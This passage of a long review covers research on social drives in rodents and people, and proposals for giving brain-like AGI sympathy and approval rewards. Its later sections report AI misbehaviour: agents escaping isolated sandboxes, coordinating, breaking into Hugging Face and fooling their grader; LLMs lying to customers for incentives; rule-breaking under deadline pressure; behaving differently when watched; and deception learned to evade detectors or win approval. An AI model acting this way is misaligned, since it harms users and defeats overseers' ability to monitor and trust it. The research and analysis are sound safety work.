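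Márquez and colleagues (2015), in *Prosocial Choice in Rats Depends on Food-Seeking Behavior Displayed by Recipients*, tested whether rats help a partner that is not in distress. A rat chose between two sides of a maze and got the same food on either side, but one side also gave food to a partner in a neighboring maze. The rats usually chose the side that fed the partner. Hernandez-Lallement, van Wingerden and colleagues (2015), in *Rats prefer mutual rewards in a prosocial choice task*, also found that rats chose to feed a partner more often than expected by chance.

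Márquez and colleagues then varied whether the partner received food and whether it could show which side it wanted. The rats' generosity depended on seeing the partner try to reach the food and then get it. A rule that rewarded a rat whenever its partner ate wouldn't predict this, because the reward wouldn't depend on what the partner did beforehand. The two rats also investigated each other more after selfish choices, which may have influenced what the chooser did next.

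In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes says the results of both rat experiments, the one with the door and the one with food, can be explained without his compassion / spite circuit. For example, rats might squeak in a certain way when happy, and other rats might find that sound rewarding. He also hasn't found evidence about whether rats will go out of their way to harm a rat they dislike. If they don't, he suggests, rodents may have only the compassionate half of the circuit.

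### Mice that tend unconscious companions

In 2025, several teams reported that mice try to revive companions that don't respond. In *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), mice given an unconscious or dead companion groomed its face and bit or pulled its tongue. ScienceAlert reports that they pulled the tongue out in half of all cases. *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* describes how the pulling wakes an anesthetized mouse sooner, through a nerve pathway from the tongue to the locus coeruleus, the brain's arousal center.

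Researchers have also found several brain areas involved in the helper's response. Sun, Wu and Hong found that the medial amygdala represents whether another mouse is unresponsive (*A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*). *Distinct oxytocin signaling pathways synergistically mediate rescue-like behavior in mice* (2025) reports that mice become distressed when they meet an anesthetized mouse, and that this distress prompts them to help.

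But it isn't clear what the mice are reacting to. Arakawa (2025) points out in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior* that Sun, Zhang and colleagues laid the unconscious and dead mice on their backs but the sleeping mice on their bellies.

| Companion | Position | Reviving behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious | On its back | Frequent |
| Dead | On its back | Frequent |
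| Asleep, probably from an anesthetic | On its belly | Rare |
| Awake | Standing or moving | Rare |

Mice seldom lie on their backs, so the unusual posture and exposed mouth may have triggered ordinary grooming. A test with unconscious mice lying on their bellies could help decide between the two explanations. The difference would matter to engineers because a machine built on the posture rule would ignore an unconscious person who had fallen face down.

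### Agreement and praise in people

The best-known human experiment, conducted by Vasily Klucharev and colleagues in 2009, tested conformity to a group. Participants rated women's faces, saw what was supposedly a group's average rating, and later rated the faces again. Their second ratings moved toward the group's. According to *The neuroscience of social conformity*, brain scans showed that disagreement with the group raised activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex that processes conflict and lowered it in the nucleus accumbens. The larger these changes, the more likely participants were to conform.

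The drop in the nucleus accumbens resembles the dip in a monkey's dopamine activity when expected juice doesn't arrive. If the two signals work the same way, disagreement would be a kind of missing reward, and people would conform to avoid it. Recordings of electrical activity at the scalp partly support this. In *ERP correlates of social conformity in a line judgment task*, people who disagreed with a group about lines had a stronger error-like response on trials where they later changed their minds. *MEG Signatures of a Perceived Match or Mismatch* cites two further studies in which disagreement produced the response that usually follows a worse-than-expected outcome.

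Another scanning study reproduced only part of the original result. *Neural Mechanisms Involved in Social Conformity and Psychopathic Traits* found no extra activity in the conflict area when people disagreed with the group. It also found that the nucleus accumbens became more active when people agreed, whereas the original study found that it became less active when they disagreed. This difference may be minor, since in both studies the area was more active after agreement than after disagreement.

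A more serious problem is that the nucleus accumbens also responds to surprising or important events, so its activity doesn't prove that agreement is rewarding. Mauter and Liljeholm (2026), in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, tested the reward explanation directly. Groups of three people gambled online, each choosing between two shapes and then seeing the payoffs and the others' choices. The researchers compared three rules for how a player's estimate V of a shape's value might change after each round:

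money only: change in V = α(m − V)

social reward: change in V = α(m + γc − V)

imitation: change in V = α(m − Vₘ) + β(c − V꜀)

Here m is the money the shape paid and c is the number of other players who chose it. γ is how much agreement is worth to the player, and α and β are learning rates. In the imitation rule, Vₘ is the part of the estimate learned from money, and V꜀ is the part learned from other players' choices.

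Both social rules predict that a player will stay with a losing shape more often if the others chose it too, and players did. Only the social reward rule predicts that players will also come to like things that merely accompany agreement, since people tend to like whatever appears alongside a reward. To test this, the researchers changed the color of both shapes after each choice to match the result. In the first study, with 119 players, colors that accompanied winning became more pleasant, while colors that accompanied agreement didn't. The imitation rule also fitted the choices better than the social reward rule. A second study brought the total to 359 participants and found much the same.

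These results weaken the case that conformity depends on reward, and they fit Leibo and colleagues' theory that people follow norms by completing patterns. They are weaker evidence against Approval Reward, because the other players were strangers who expressed no opinion of the participant, and picking the same shape as a stranger is very different from pleasing someone who matters. Winning money also had only a small effect on the colors, so the test might have missed a weaker effect of agreement. Reward and imitation also aren't always clearly distinct. In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020) treat other people's choices as something that works like a reward in learning.

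Experiments on praise come closer to Approval Reward. In 2008, Keise Izuma and colleagues reported that parts of the striatum responded both when people won money and when they learned that strangers thought well of them. In 2009, Dean Mobbs and colleagues linked the pleasure of watching someone else win a game to the ventral striatum, and found that the response depended on how similar the winner seemed to the viewer. Both findings are compatible with Byrnes's circuit, but neither explains how the brain recognizes that a sentence is praise or that another person's win is good news.

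### Whether Byrnes's complaint is fair

Byrnes's complaint seems fair for research on people, but less so for research on rodents. The human scanning studies show where activity appears and suggest a learning signal, but Mauter and Liljeholm needed a behavioral test to find out whether agreement is a reward. In the rodent research, Liu and colleagues changed what a mouse could see, hear and feel until they had worked out part of a rule, and the rat experiments did something similar with familiarity and food-seeking.

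The rat experiments don't identify which cells apply the rule. Geng and colleagues describe a circuit in detail but leave out the signals that trigger it. Combining the two approaches would be more useful than tracing another dopamine pathway. For example, researchers could record from the hypothalamus while a rat that once refused to help rats of an unfamiliar strain learns to help them.

### Finding the proposed cells

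The mouse methods could also test several parts of Byrnes's hypothesis. The following tests are inferences from his account:

| Proposed part | What to measure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Social attention reflex | Activity in the preoptic area when a mouse meets a companion, and when a familiar sound merely announces one | No cells respond to both |
| Shift of attention away from the body | The cortex's response to the animal's own bodily signals while researchers switch those cells on | The response stays the same |
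| Friend and enemy signals | Activity in the hypothalamus before and after a rat lives with an unfamiliar strain | No cells change along with the rat's willingness to help |
| Compassion and spite | Dopamine release when a friend gets food and when a rival does | Dopamine rises equally for both |

A negative result in one region wouldn't be conclusive, because Byrnes is unsure where most of these cells are. Silencing cells can also give misleading results. When Liu and colleagues silenced the reunion cells, mice didn't seek more contact, even though activating the same cells had reduced it. The researchers suspect that they missed some of the cells or that another mechanism took over.

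Researchers can't use brain scanners to do most of these tests in people. A typical scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons at each point, so it couldn't distinguish two opposing groups of cells that lie side by side, as the isolation and reunion cells do in mice.

The broad findings in mice probably apply to people, because the hypothalamus controls basic needs such as hunger in similar ways across mammals, but the details are less likely to. Isolated mice of the most sensitive strain sought out soft cloth, but mice of another common laboratory strain didn't, so a finding in one strain may not hold even for other mice. Fadok says human studies that link concern for others to the amygdala and the dopamine area are consistent with Geng and colleagues' circuit, but don't show that people have the same one. He also notes that most of the experiments on the circuit's mechanism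 used male mice, whereas Liu and colleagues used only females. None of the experiments here tests whether mice want to be admired, the motive that matters most in Byrnes's account of human norms.

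## Artificial agents trained to follow norms

Engineers can add social terms to an artificial agent's reward function before neuroscientists find the human one. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) tested a "guilt" penalty for earning more than other agents and an "envy" penalty for earning less. In a game where apples grew only if someone cleaned up waste, groups of five agents with the guilt penalty cooperated, but selfish agents could exploit them. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) trained each agent to predict what its group would punish and rewarded it for punishing the same things. These groups also cooperated better, although some settled on growing a kind of berry that none of the agents preferred. The gains soon faded unless the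 researchers froze the predictors partway through training. One possible reason is that once punishment had eliminated a behavior, the predictors got no more examples of it and stopped predicting that the group would punish it.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a newcomer can learn a norm from public sanctions. The newcomer enters a simulated café or shop where the other agents enforce a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as lining up in a zigzag. A red X appears on anyone who breaks it. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule, and then has to run errands without breaking it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the best of the language models tested, succeeded 55.3% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 44.0% of the time, but 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than following it. The best human attempts succeeded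 88% of the time on a sample of the rules.

Agents that learned by reinforcement alone did much worse. A separate agent was trained on each rule for a million steps, and the better of two designs succeeded 12.7% of the time. The other design could complete every errand when violations and collisions weren't penalized, but only about a tenth of them when they were. The language models learned mostly from their own violations. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a wrong rule while other agents made 173 unpunished moves that contradicted it, and revised it only after getting a red X itself. Most human participants said they had relied at least partly on watching others.

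### Concern for others in the reward

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, based a small grid world on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen in. An agent gets 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. It can smash vats, some of which hold a trapped person. The researchers wanted it to free the person, spare the other vats and still reach the goal, but the environment rewards only the last of these. They therefore added two terms:

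total reward = (E − αN + βM) / ((α + β)/2)

Here E is the environment's reward, N a penalty for side effects, M an empathy term, and α and β are weights. To compute N and M, the agent invents many goals by giving random rewards to different states. It learns from its own experience how well it could pursue each goal from any position. N measures how much an action reduces the agent's own prospects, compared with doing nothing. M measures how much the action changes the prospects of someone in the other person's position.

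A simplified calculation shows why M favors freeing people. If each square has a random reward between 0 and 1 and moving takes no time, someone stuck on one square can expect 0.5, while someone who can choose the best of nine can expect 0.9. The agent can learn this difference because it can get stuck in a vat too. Byrnes likewise thinks the brain learns to recognize other people's feelings from a person's own feelings, though M measures freedom of action instead.

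| Map and measure | Task reward only | With N | With M | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a vat on the direct route: rescued | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Person in a vat off the route: rescued | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Empty vat on the direct route: left intact | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |

On the first map, the agent with only a task reward looks almost as kind as the agent with empathy, because it smashes the vat to take a shortcut. The difference appears on the second map, where a rescue requires a detour. In an older method, Empathy DQN, the agent judges another's situation by its own task. It rescued people on some maps but often failed when a rescue required a detour.

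The combined reward worked less well on a C-shaped map with no trapped person, where the agent left 67% of the vats intact, compared with 50% for the agent with only a task reward. The program gives the agent the person's exact position as a separate input, so nobody had to solve the symbol grounding problem. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their environment is too simple and that their mechanism doesn't require the agent to understand morality.

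In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) first recorded 3,456 rounds of a game between two people, one controlling a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, who both want to cross an intersection first. Each player starts with 50 points, loses some for changing speed, and gains 50 for crossing first. A collision erases both scores and deducts 150 points from the pedestrian and 100 from the driver. In the best rounds, the outcome became predictable early, one player claimed priority while the other yielded, and the player with the better starting position usually went first.

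The main experiment put these principles into a language model's instructions and trained a small, fast network to copy the model's decisions. Pairs made up of one person and this network scored 43% more than pairs of people. Networks that copied human players' moves did worse in simulated games. The one trained only on the best human rounds did worse than those also trained on poorer rounds, perhaps because it never learned to recover from a bad start.

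A supplementary experiment put the norms into the reward itself. The researchers trained two reinforcement learning agents for 256,000 decisions each. The baseline agent's reward covered its score and progress, with penalties for changing speed and risking a collision. The norm-trained agent also received:

added reward = 0.010 × ΔW/100 − 0.010 × max(0, E − 5.27) − 0.020 × |S − 90|/90

ΔW is the change in the two players' combined expected score, and E here is the uncertainty about the outcome, added up over the crossing. S is the sum of the two players' angles, each of which runs from 0° (selfish driving or walking) to 90° (altruistic). S is close to 90° when one player presses ahead and the other yields. There is no separate term for awareness of advantage.

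By the end of training, the estimated probability of a collision was about 0.15 for the baseline agent and 0.05 for the norm-trained one. In a later tournament among ten policies, with 1,000 games for each pairing, the norm-trained agent came first both in its own score and in the two players' combined score. The baseline agent did fairly well on its own score but much less well on the combined score.

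This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norms. The researchers also doubled the norm-trained agent's penalty for risking a collision, from 0.015 to 0.030, and lowered its reward for progress. The welfare term adds to the problem. In the reward's estimate, the player who crosses first gets 100 points and the other gets 50, so the combined score is 150 whoever goes first. A collision makes it −250. If p is the probability of a collision, then:

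W = 150(1 − p) − 250p = 150 − 400p

Caring about the other player's score therefore amounts to a further penalty for collisions. The norm-trained agent also scored highest itself, so the experiment can't show whether it would keep the norm when doing so lowered its own score. Its opponents were networks trained to copy people or language models, much like those it had faced in training.

### Norms that later training undoes

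If an agent keeps learning, new rewards can undo the norms it has acquired. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) studied this in *Alignment by Socialization*, using small neural networks that chose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. They call learning this choice from what people reward "socialization", though their experiment used a formula in place of human judgment. The experiment included 144 situations with different stakes, and in 60 of them the formula never rewarded breaking the rule.

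The networks first spent 20,000 rounds in this environment, about 139 for each situation. They then moved to a "sandbox" that rewarded only the task. Some networks trained on their newest experience alone, while others also replayed their whole history.

| What the network learned to do | Replay | Rule-breaking in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which action earns a reward | No | Over 97% after about 3.5 rounds per situation |
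| Predict which action earns a reward | Yes | 12% after 21 rounds per situation |
| Repeat its own rewarded actions | No | 100% after 10 rounds per situation |
| Repeat its own rewarded actions | Yes | None |

The researchers compare the networks with an ideal learner that simply counts its experiences. If it starts with no preference, has h rounds of socialization in a situation and then n rounds in the sandbox, its chance of breaking the rule is:

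(1 + n) / (2 + h + n)

With h at 139 and n at 21, this is about 14%, close to the second network's 12%. After 100 rounds of socialization, it takes 100 sandbox rounds before the learner is as likely to break the rule as to follow it in a single decision, but it will probably break the rule at least once within the first 12. After 1,000 rounds of socialization, those figures rise to 1,000 and 37. Ten times as much socialization therefore makes the first violation take only about three times as long.

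The network in the last row, which seems the safest, failed another test. After socialization, the researchers raised the value of completing the task to twice the highest level in training, while conduct still mattered just as much. The network broke the rule 69% of the time, though it had never done so at familiar stakes. The networks that predicted rewards broke it only 8–9% of the time. This is worrying for brain-like AGI, which would learn from the results of its own actions and might meet temptations far larger than any in its training. However, the networks are tiny, and they can't ask for clarification or manipulate whoever judges them.

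### Norms learned from human text

Language models follow many norms although nobody designed a social drive for them. In *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, Byrnes attributes this to their imitation of people, who have Approval Reward. On the optimistic reading, models acquire the motive itself by learning from human text, including the scruples people describe having in private. This would be more plausible if, as Leibo and colleagues theorize, people themselves follow norms by completing patterns.

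Pessimists reply that the behavior is fake, brittle or unstable, and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes doesn't take a side, because he doesn't expect language models to become AGI. He is sure that an AGI based on reinforcement learning would have no Approval Reward unless its programmers wrote it in.

Some recent evidence favors the optimists. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models generate more reasoning when told to lie than when told to tell the truth, and mentions the suggestion that honesty may be a stable default. But it also suggests that lying goes against the models' fine-tuning, the later training in which developers teach them to be helpful, honest and harmless. If so, their honesty doesn't come only from human text. Some of the extra reasoning may also come from checking that the answers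 are false.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested eighteen models as customer-service agents. The researchers first confirmed that a model knew what a customer was entitled to, then gave it an incentive to deny the entitlement. How much the models lied varied substantially between model families and types of business. Fine-tuning for honesty reduced the lying, so developers can strengthen the norm of honesty, at least in the setting they train for.

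An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 supports both sides. As Brennan and colleagues describe it, the company gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks in environments meant to be isolated. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Much of the activity was aimed at understanding or fooling the system that graded them. But investigators also found refusals, restraint and cases of agents helping others with no benefit to themselves.

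*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of brittleness. The researchers had twelve language models, most of which companies can run themselves, act as a company's purchasing assistant. Environmental law required certified suppliers, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a command without mentioning a penalty, ten of the models complied every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Five models still complied every time, but compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for its Gemma 4. When the fine was larger and more likely, Gemini's compliance returned to 100%.

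People can react to fines in the same way. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that parents collected their children late more often after daycares began fining them for it. Language models may therefore have learned this human weakness along with the norm. Urgency had an even larger effect. When the instructions only mentioned the law and a small fine, and an employee cited a deadline, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less. Only Qwen 3.5 returned to full compliance when told to obey the law whatever the user asked. The models were usually open about their violations, mentioning the regulation in 96% of them.

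Further training might also weaken imitated norms. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which language models could join a group that punished free-riders or one that didn't. Models tuned for reasoning chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the punishing group and cooperated. The models probably differed in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that training for reasoning was responsible.

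### Breaking a norm in private

These experiments show that agents can learn to comply in settings like those they trained in. To test for sincere norm-following, researchers would need an agent that knows the norm, would gain by breaking it, and believes nobody can find out. None of the studies combines all three conditions.

| Study | Gain from breaking the norm | What follows a violation |
|---|---|---|
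| Hughes and colleagues | More apples | The guilt penalty, every time |
| Tong and colleagues | A shorter route | Loss of the empathy reward, every time |
| Yang and colleagues | None overall | A greater risk of collision, which costs points |
| Li and colleagues | A shorter route | A public sanction, every time |
| Brennan and colleagues, in the sandbox | The task reward | No penalty, and training reinforces the violation |
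| Okamoto and colleagues | Savings for the company, not the model | A possible fine for the company |
| *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* | Meeting an incentive to deny a valid claim | A possible loss of the customer's trust |

In one of Hughes and colleagues' games, a guilty agent gave its own apples to another player, although this could only reduce its own supply. The reward formula compared the two players' apples at every step and penalized the agent for keeping more than its share, so the gift only looks like private generosity. The game supplied exact figures for this comparison, whereas an AGI would have to infer how people were doing. Brennan and colleagues' sandbox comes closest to a world without supervision, but its networks have no concept of being watched.

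A different problem is that language models can represent being watched. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that they behave differently when the context describes them as under observation. Telling them that they are alone may not help. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that human subjects can doubt such an assurance or suspect a test, and models might do the same. Okamoto and colleagues set their experiment in an ordinary workplace chat to reduce this suspicion. Participants in the die-rolling experiments could be sure of their privacy, but it is much harder to give a language model a similar guarantee, since its developers can record every word it produces.

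## Building human-like social rewards into an AGI

In the grid world with the vats, the program told the agent exactly where the trapped person was, but nobody can give an AGI a list of everyone's feelings. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* imagines a team that has built a brain-like AGI that works well but lies and cheats whenever that benefits it. The team asks Byrnes what to put in the reward function. If Byrnes is right about the circuit for sympathy and approval, the team would have to supply three things: labeled concepts of human feelings inside the learned model, a way to make the AGI use those concepts when it attends to people, and a rule that turns the result into reward.

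### Labels for human feelings

The team could copy biology by giving the AGI emotions. As in Byrnes's account of the brain, a short-term predictor trained on the AGI's own stress would then also respond to other people's stress, without any hand labeling. But the AGI's emotions would have to resemble human ones, and nobody has a detailed model of human emotions. Byrnes thinks a complete wiring diagram of a human brain, plus a huge amount of interpretation, might provide one. The AGI might also lack the experiences that connect feelings with their outward signs. For example, without a face, it couldn't learn from its own smiles how smiling relates to feelings.

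Alternatively, the team could use interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a trained network represent. The AGI would watch a lot of video and form its own concepts of human emotion to help it predict what people do. Programmers would then find these concepts and label them. The AGI might not need any emotions itself, but the labels could become inaccurate as it kept learning. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes adds that a company that kept pausing its AGI to re-examine it would probably lose to a less careful competitor.

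Programmers could also build the concepts into the AGI by hand, much as many evolutionary psychologists think the genome builds them into the brain. They would then know where each concept was. Byrnes suspects that this idea doesn't quite make sense, because listing the emotions is easy, but the AGI would still have to learn how grief looks and sounds, what causes it, and how it differs from tiredness. He leans toward interpretability for now.

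Many safety researchers object to using interpretability in training. If developers punish a network whenever a detector finds a deceptive thought, the network may become more honest, or it may learn deceptive thoughts that the detector misses. Eliezer Yudkowsky warned of this in 2022, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the most forbidden technique". Byrnes agrees with them about language models, but in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he argues that brains already do something similar, since merely believing that a friend is suffering triggers an innate reaction.

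He thinks brains avoid the most obvious form of the problem because they store beliefs and desires separately. Reward trains the critic, while the world model learns from whether its predictions come true. A penalty for deceptive thoughts therefore doesn't directly teach the world model to disguise them.

A week after publishing this argument, Byrnes added a qualification. If the AGI happens to try a deception that the detector misses, the reward makes it more likely to do the same again, even though the reward didn't create the original plan. The same would happen with a lie that supervisors missed.

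Something similar may happen in people. Byrnes suggests that some autistic adults find other people's anger so overwhelming that they learn to avoid their gut reaction to it, even though they know the person is angry. That knowledge no longer has much effect on what they want. An AGI could likewise understand that someone was in pain without this affecting its reward.

### Getting the AGI to think about people

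A label for distress is useless unless the AGI applies it to someone. The only approach Byrnes finds plausible is to copy the innate human detectors for faces, voices and so on. Engineers can build these with ordinary machine learning, and he is sure that adequate detectors for human speech already exist. When a detector fired, it would trigger a version of the social attention reflex, and a predictor would extend that reflex to people who weren't there.

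Programmers could instead search the world model for the concept of a person and use that as the trigger. This would cover people the AGI knows only from text, but it would lack the regular correction that real faces and voices provide. A hand-built concept of a person would still need detectors to connect it with what the AGI sees and hears.

Byrnes would also give the AGI a small reward for attending to people, since sympathy alone gives it a reason to look away from suffering. Suppose attention adds 0.2 to the reward, and sympathy adds 0.4 if the other person is happy and subtracts 0.4 if they are suffering. Helping someone become happy then yields 0.6. But if the AGI sees no way to help, watching yields −0.2 and looking away yields 0, so it looks away and may not notice when help becomes possible. Raising the attention reward to 0.5 would keep it watching, but it would then find the company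 of suffering people mildly pleasant, at 0.1. This may be the lesser problem, since it would still prefer them to be happy.

### Whom the AGI would care about

The detectors, together with what the AGI learns from them, would largely determine whose feelings mattered to it. In people, this machinery responds reliably to family members and not at all to bacteria, but individuals and cultures differ on the cases in between. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start caring about them after reading a blog post, or because their friends do. Byrnes speculates that realistic statues seemed alive to adults in the Near East until around 1300–800 BC, which might explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols.

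An AGI that didn't recognize some people as people might be as indifferent to them as most humans are to bacteria. If its detectors for people also responded to teddy bears, it might spend resources that people needed on the toys' welfare. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes cites Google engineer Blake Lemoine's attempt to help the chatbot LaMDA as a real case of misplaced concern.

Even an accurate detector can make many errors when most of what it classifies isn't human. Suppose an AGI comes across 100 people and 10,000 other things, and its detector is right 99% of the time about both. It will miss one person and mistake 100 things for people, so about half of the things it treats as people won't be people. A stricter detector would exclude more teddy bears but also miss more people. Further learning might correct some of these errors, though an AGI that found its concern unpleasant would also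 have a motive to explain it away.

Learning can also extend concern beyond what the detectors recognize. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being that offers to get his spouse a small bubble tea if he lets it destroy a distant planet of happy, peaceful aliens. The aliens have no faces and communicate by gurgling, so they wouldn't set off his innate detectors, and nobody would ever find out. He would refuse because the thought of their suffering is unpleasant in itself. An AGI that learned concern in the same way might care about beings its designers never considered. But it might also learn during testing to care about the wrong set of beings, and Byrnes mentions that an AI might feel compassion for other AIs and none for people.

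Byrnes is inclined to tune the AGI to people, not animals, although people's own detectors seem to respond to some animals too. Animals' welfare would then depend on how much people wanted them to do well. Byrnes says people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice. That is weak protection, since kindness to animals often does require some.

### Turning feelings into reward

Byrnes knows of no good alternative to biology for the reward rule either. The rule might be short, like the illustrative formula for the circuit, but the AGI would need the right experiences for the rule to work on. Online videos could provide Sympathy Reward, because they show people who are happy or suffering, but not Approval Reward, because those people aren't reacting to the AGI. The AGI would have to talk with live humans to get Approval Reward. For example, someone might ask it to solve a problem and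 say "great!" when it did.

Unlike parents, who can't choose whom their teenagers admire, engineers could choose whose approval matters to an AGI. In people, the strength of the response to approval depends on arousal, which rises for many reasons. Byrnes thinks that even another person's height has an effect, because a tall person could beat you up. Engineers could replace arousal with a video classifier that picks out the people whose approval should count. Those people would have a lot of influence over the AGI, so it would matter who chose them.

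### What to copy and what to leave out

Byrnes would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and drop the two rewards that apply to enemies. He would also leave out the drives for play, lust and being feared, because he doesn't see how they would help make an AGI safe. He would leave out love as well, because he thinks the engineering principles behind it are probably much like those behind sympathy and approval.

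The simplest way to remove spite is to keep the friend-or-enemy signal always positive. The AGI would then never enjoy anyone's suffering, though it could still stop a bully out of sympathy for the victims. It might also be less inclined to punish people for breaking harmless norms, which seems a minor drawback and may even be an advantage. Byrnes suggests in *Social drives 2* that such punishment comes from treating someone as an enemy.

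However, removing spite could damage the AGI's ability to read other people. If the team copied biology, an AGI that had never felt spite would have no examples of it to learn from, so its reward function might mistake someone's gloating for ordinary happiness. Byrnes suggests keeping spite at a very low level, perhaps only during training, or using interpretability to find the concept instead. Even a low level could be harmful in a powerful AGI, and spite felt only during training could leave lasting habits, so interpretability looks like the better choice if it works.

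Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who has debated these questions with Byrnes, would copy even less. He thinks a few general motives explain most human behavior: curiosity, altruism and "empowerment", meaning control over what happens next. One measure of empowerment is how much information an agent's choice of action carries about the next state. An agent has two bits of empowerment if its four possible actions reliably lead to four different outcomes, and none if they all lead to the same outcome. On this view, people want status because it gives them influence over others, so engineers who want a safe AGI need to copy only empathy and altruism.

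Byrnes thinks sympathy alone would be dangerous. An AGI that only wanted people to feel good might put everyone on a heroin drip, like the robot in his critique of LeCun. Sympathy also pushes people slightly toward acts like slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks they mostly don't do this because of Approval Reward, which makes them proud to respect other people's wishes.

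This objection applies less clearly to Cannell's version of altruism, in which the agent adopts other people's goals, because few people have the goal of being on a heroin drip for life. But the reward function would have to extract those goals from the world model, and Byrnes's mechanism can only detect feelings. Cannell's AGI would also seek influence over people as an end in itself, so much would depend on its altruism being reliable.

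If Byrnes is right that both rewards are necessary, the team would also have to set their strengths. The AGI would pursue bliss no matter what else was lost if its sympathy were extremely strong, and would hardly care how people felt if it were extremely weak. Byrnes infers that some setting in between should work, but he doesn't know what it is.

### Two ways to become proud of honesty

Approval Reward makes people proud of particular virtues, and a designer would want some influence over which ones. Byrnes describes two ways this pride can develop, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, Bob becomes a wine expert because his friends and favorite celebrities admire wine experts. On the "desire-first" route, he loves drinking wine, and this gradually becomes part of how he sees himself.

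The person-first route is easier to understand and has some independent support. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have reinforced and punished behavior since early in human history, and that this passes norms on. But the paper defines a norm as a regularity in behavior, so its argument could be correct even if everyone followed norms only for show.

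Suppose a team wants an AGI to be honest and makes it care about the approval of a scrupulous man named Hugh. Hugh hears 100 answers, and he approves of whatever sounds honest to him:

| Kind of answer | Number | Hugh approves |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, and sounds honest | 80 | Yes |
| Honest, but so full of doubts that it sounds evasive | 10 | No |
| A lie that sounds honest | 10 | Yes |

Honest answers win the supervisor's approval 80 times out of 90, while answers that sound honest win it every time. The critic will therefore assign more value to sounding honest than to being honest. Byrnes also thinks that "coming across as honest" is the easier concept to learn, as with the supervisor's smile. The AGI would then have an ordinary drive for status and be willing to lie for approval.

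The team could try to stop the AGI's values from changing after it becomes honest but before it discovers the benefits of seeming honest. Byrnes doubts this would work, because he expects the AGI to want to seem honest before it wants to be honest.

Byrnes prefers the desire-first route. The designers would make the AGI dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things. These drives wouldn't make it honest by themselves, since any agent with goals has reason to avoid confusion. Even a con artist needs an accurate picture of the victim. The AGI would also have to become proud of being clear and truthful with others. He suggests two ways this could happen, which might work together.

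One way is through admiration. If clear thinking excites the AGI, people who think and speak clearly will excite it too, and it will come to admire them. It will then want to be someone they would approve of. It would again be seeking approval, but from people it chose because they value the truth. Like Hugh, these people could still be fooled, so this helps only if the AGI imagines them judging its actual reasoning and not just its performance.

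The other way is more obscure. People often enjoy sharing their interests even with listeners who don't care, like the eight-year-old with his video game. Byrnes used to explain this by a mistaken belief that others share one's tastes, but a highly intelligent AGI would soon correct it. He now suspects some kind of cross-talk between thoughts, which wouldn't depend on a false belief and so might persist in an AGI. He is still uncertain about the details and considers the question very important.

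His main evidence is his own temperament. He hates being confused, loves explaining what he has worked out, and worries about accuracy even when nobody would mind an error. He thinks many people who do good work on AI safety are similar. This is a weak basis for a design, because many curious people aren't especially honest. Compassion may be a second example of the desire-first route. Everyone learns that compassionate people are good to have around, and many people then become proud of being compassionate.

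Byrnes admits that nobody who knew about AI but not about humans would propose such a convoluted scheme. That could mean it is fragile, or that researchers are missing a simpler principle behind it. He also doesn't know whether the desire-first route would require the AGI to have human-like emotions. If it did, programmers couldn't rely only on interpretability to find and label concepts. They would also need a detailed model of human emotions, which nobody has. He wonders whether they could use interpretability to create pride in a chosen virtue more directly, but he hasn't worked out how.

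### A field of reward function design

In December 2025 Byrnes argued in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that far too few people work on designing reward functions. A small change to a reward function can produce a completely different agent. If AlphaZero received +1 for losing at Reversi and −1 for winning, it would become superhuman at losing. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning probably has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about how to maximize it. He makes the same complaint about neuroscience, and he wants AI researchers to explore a wider range of reward functions.

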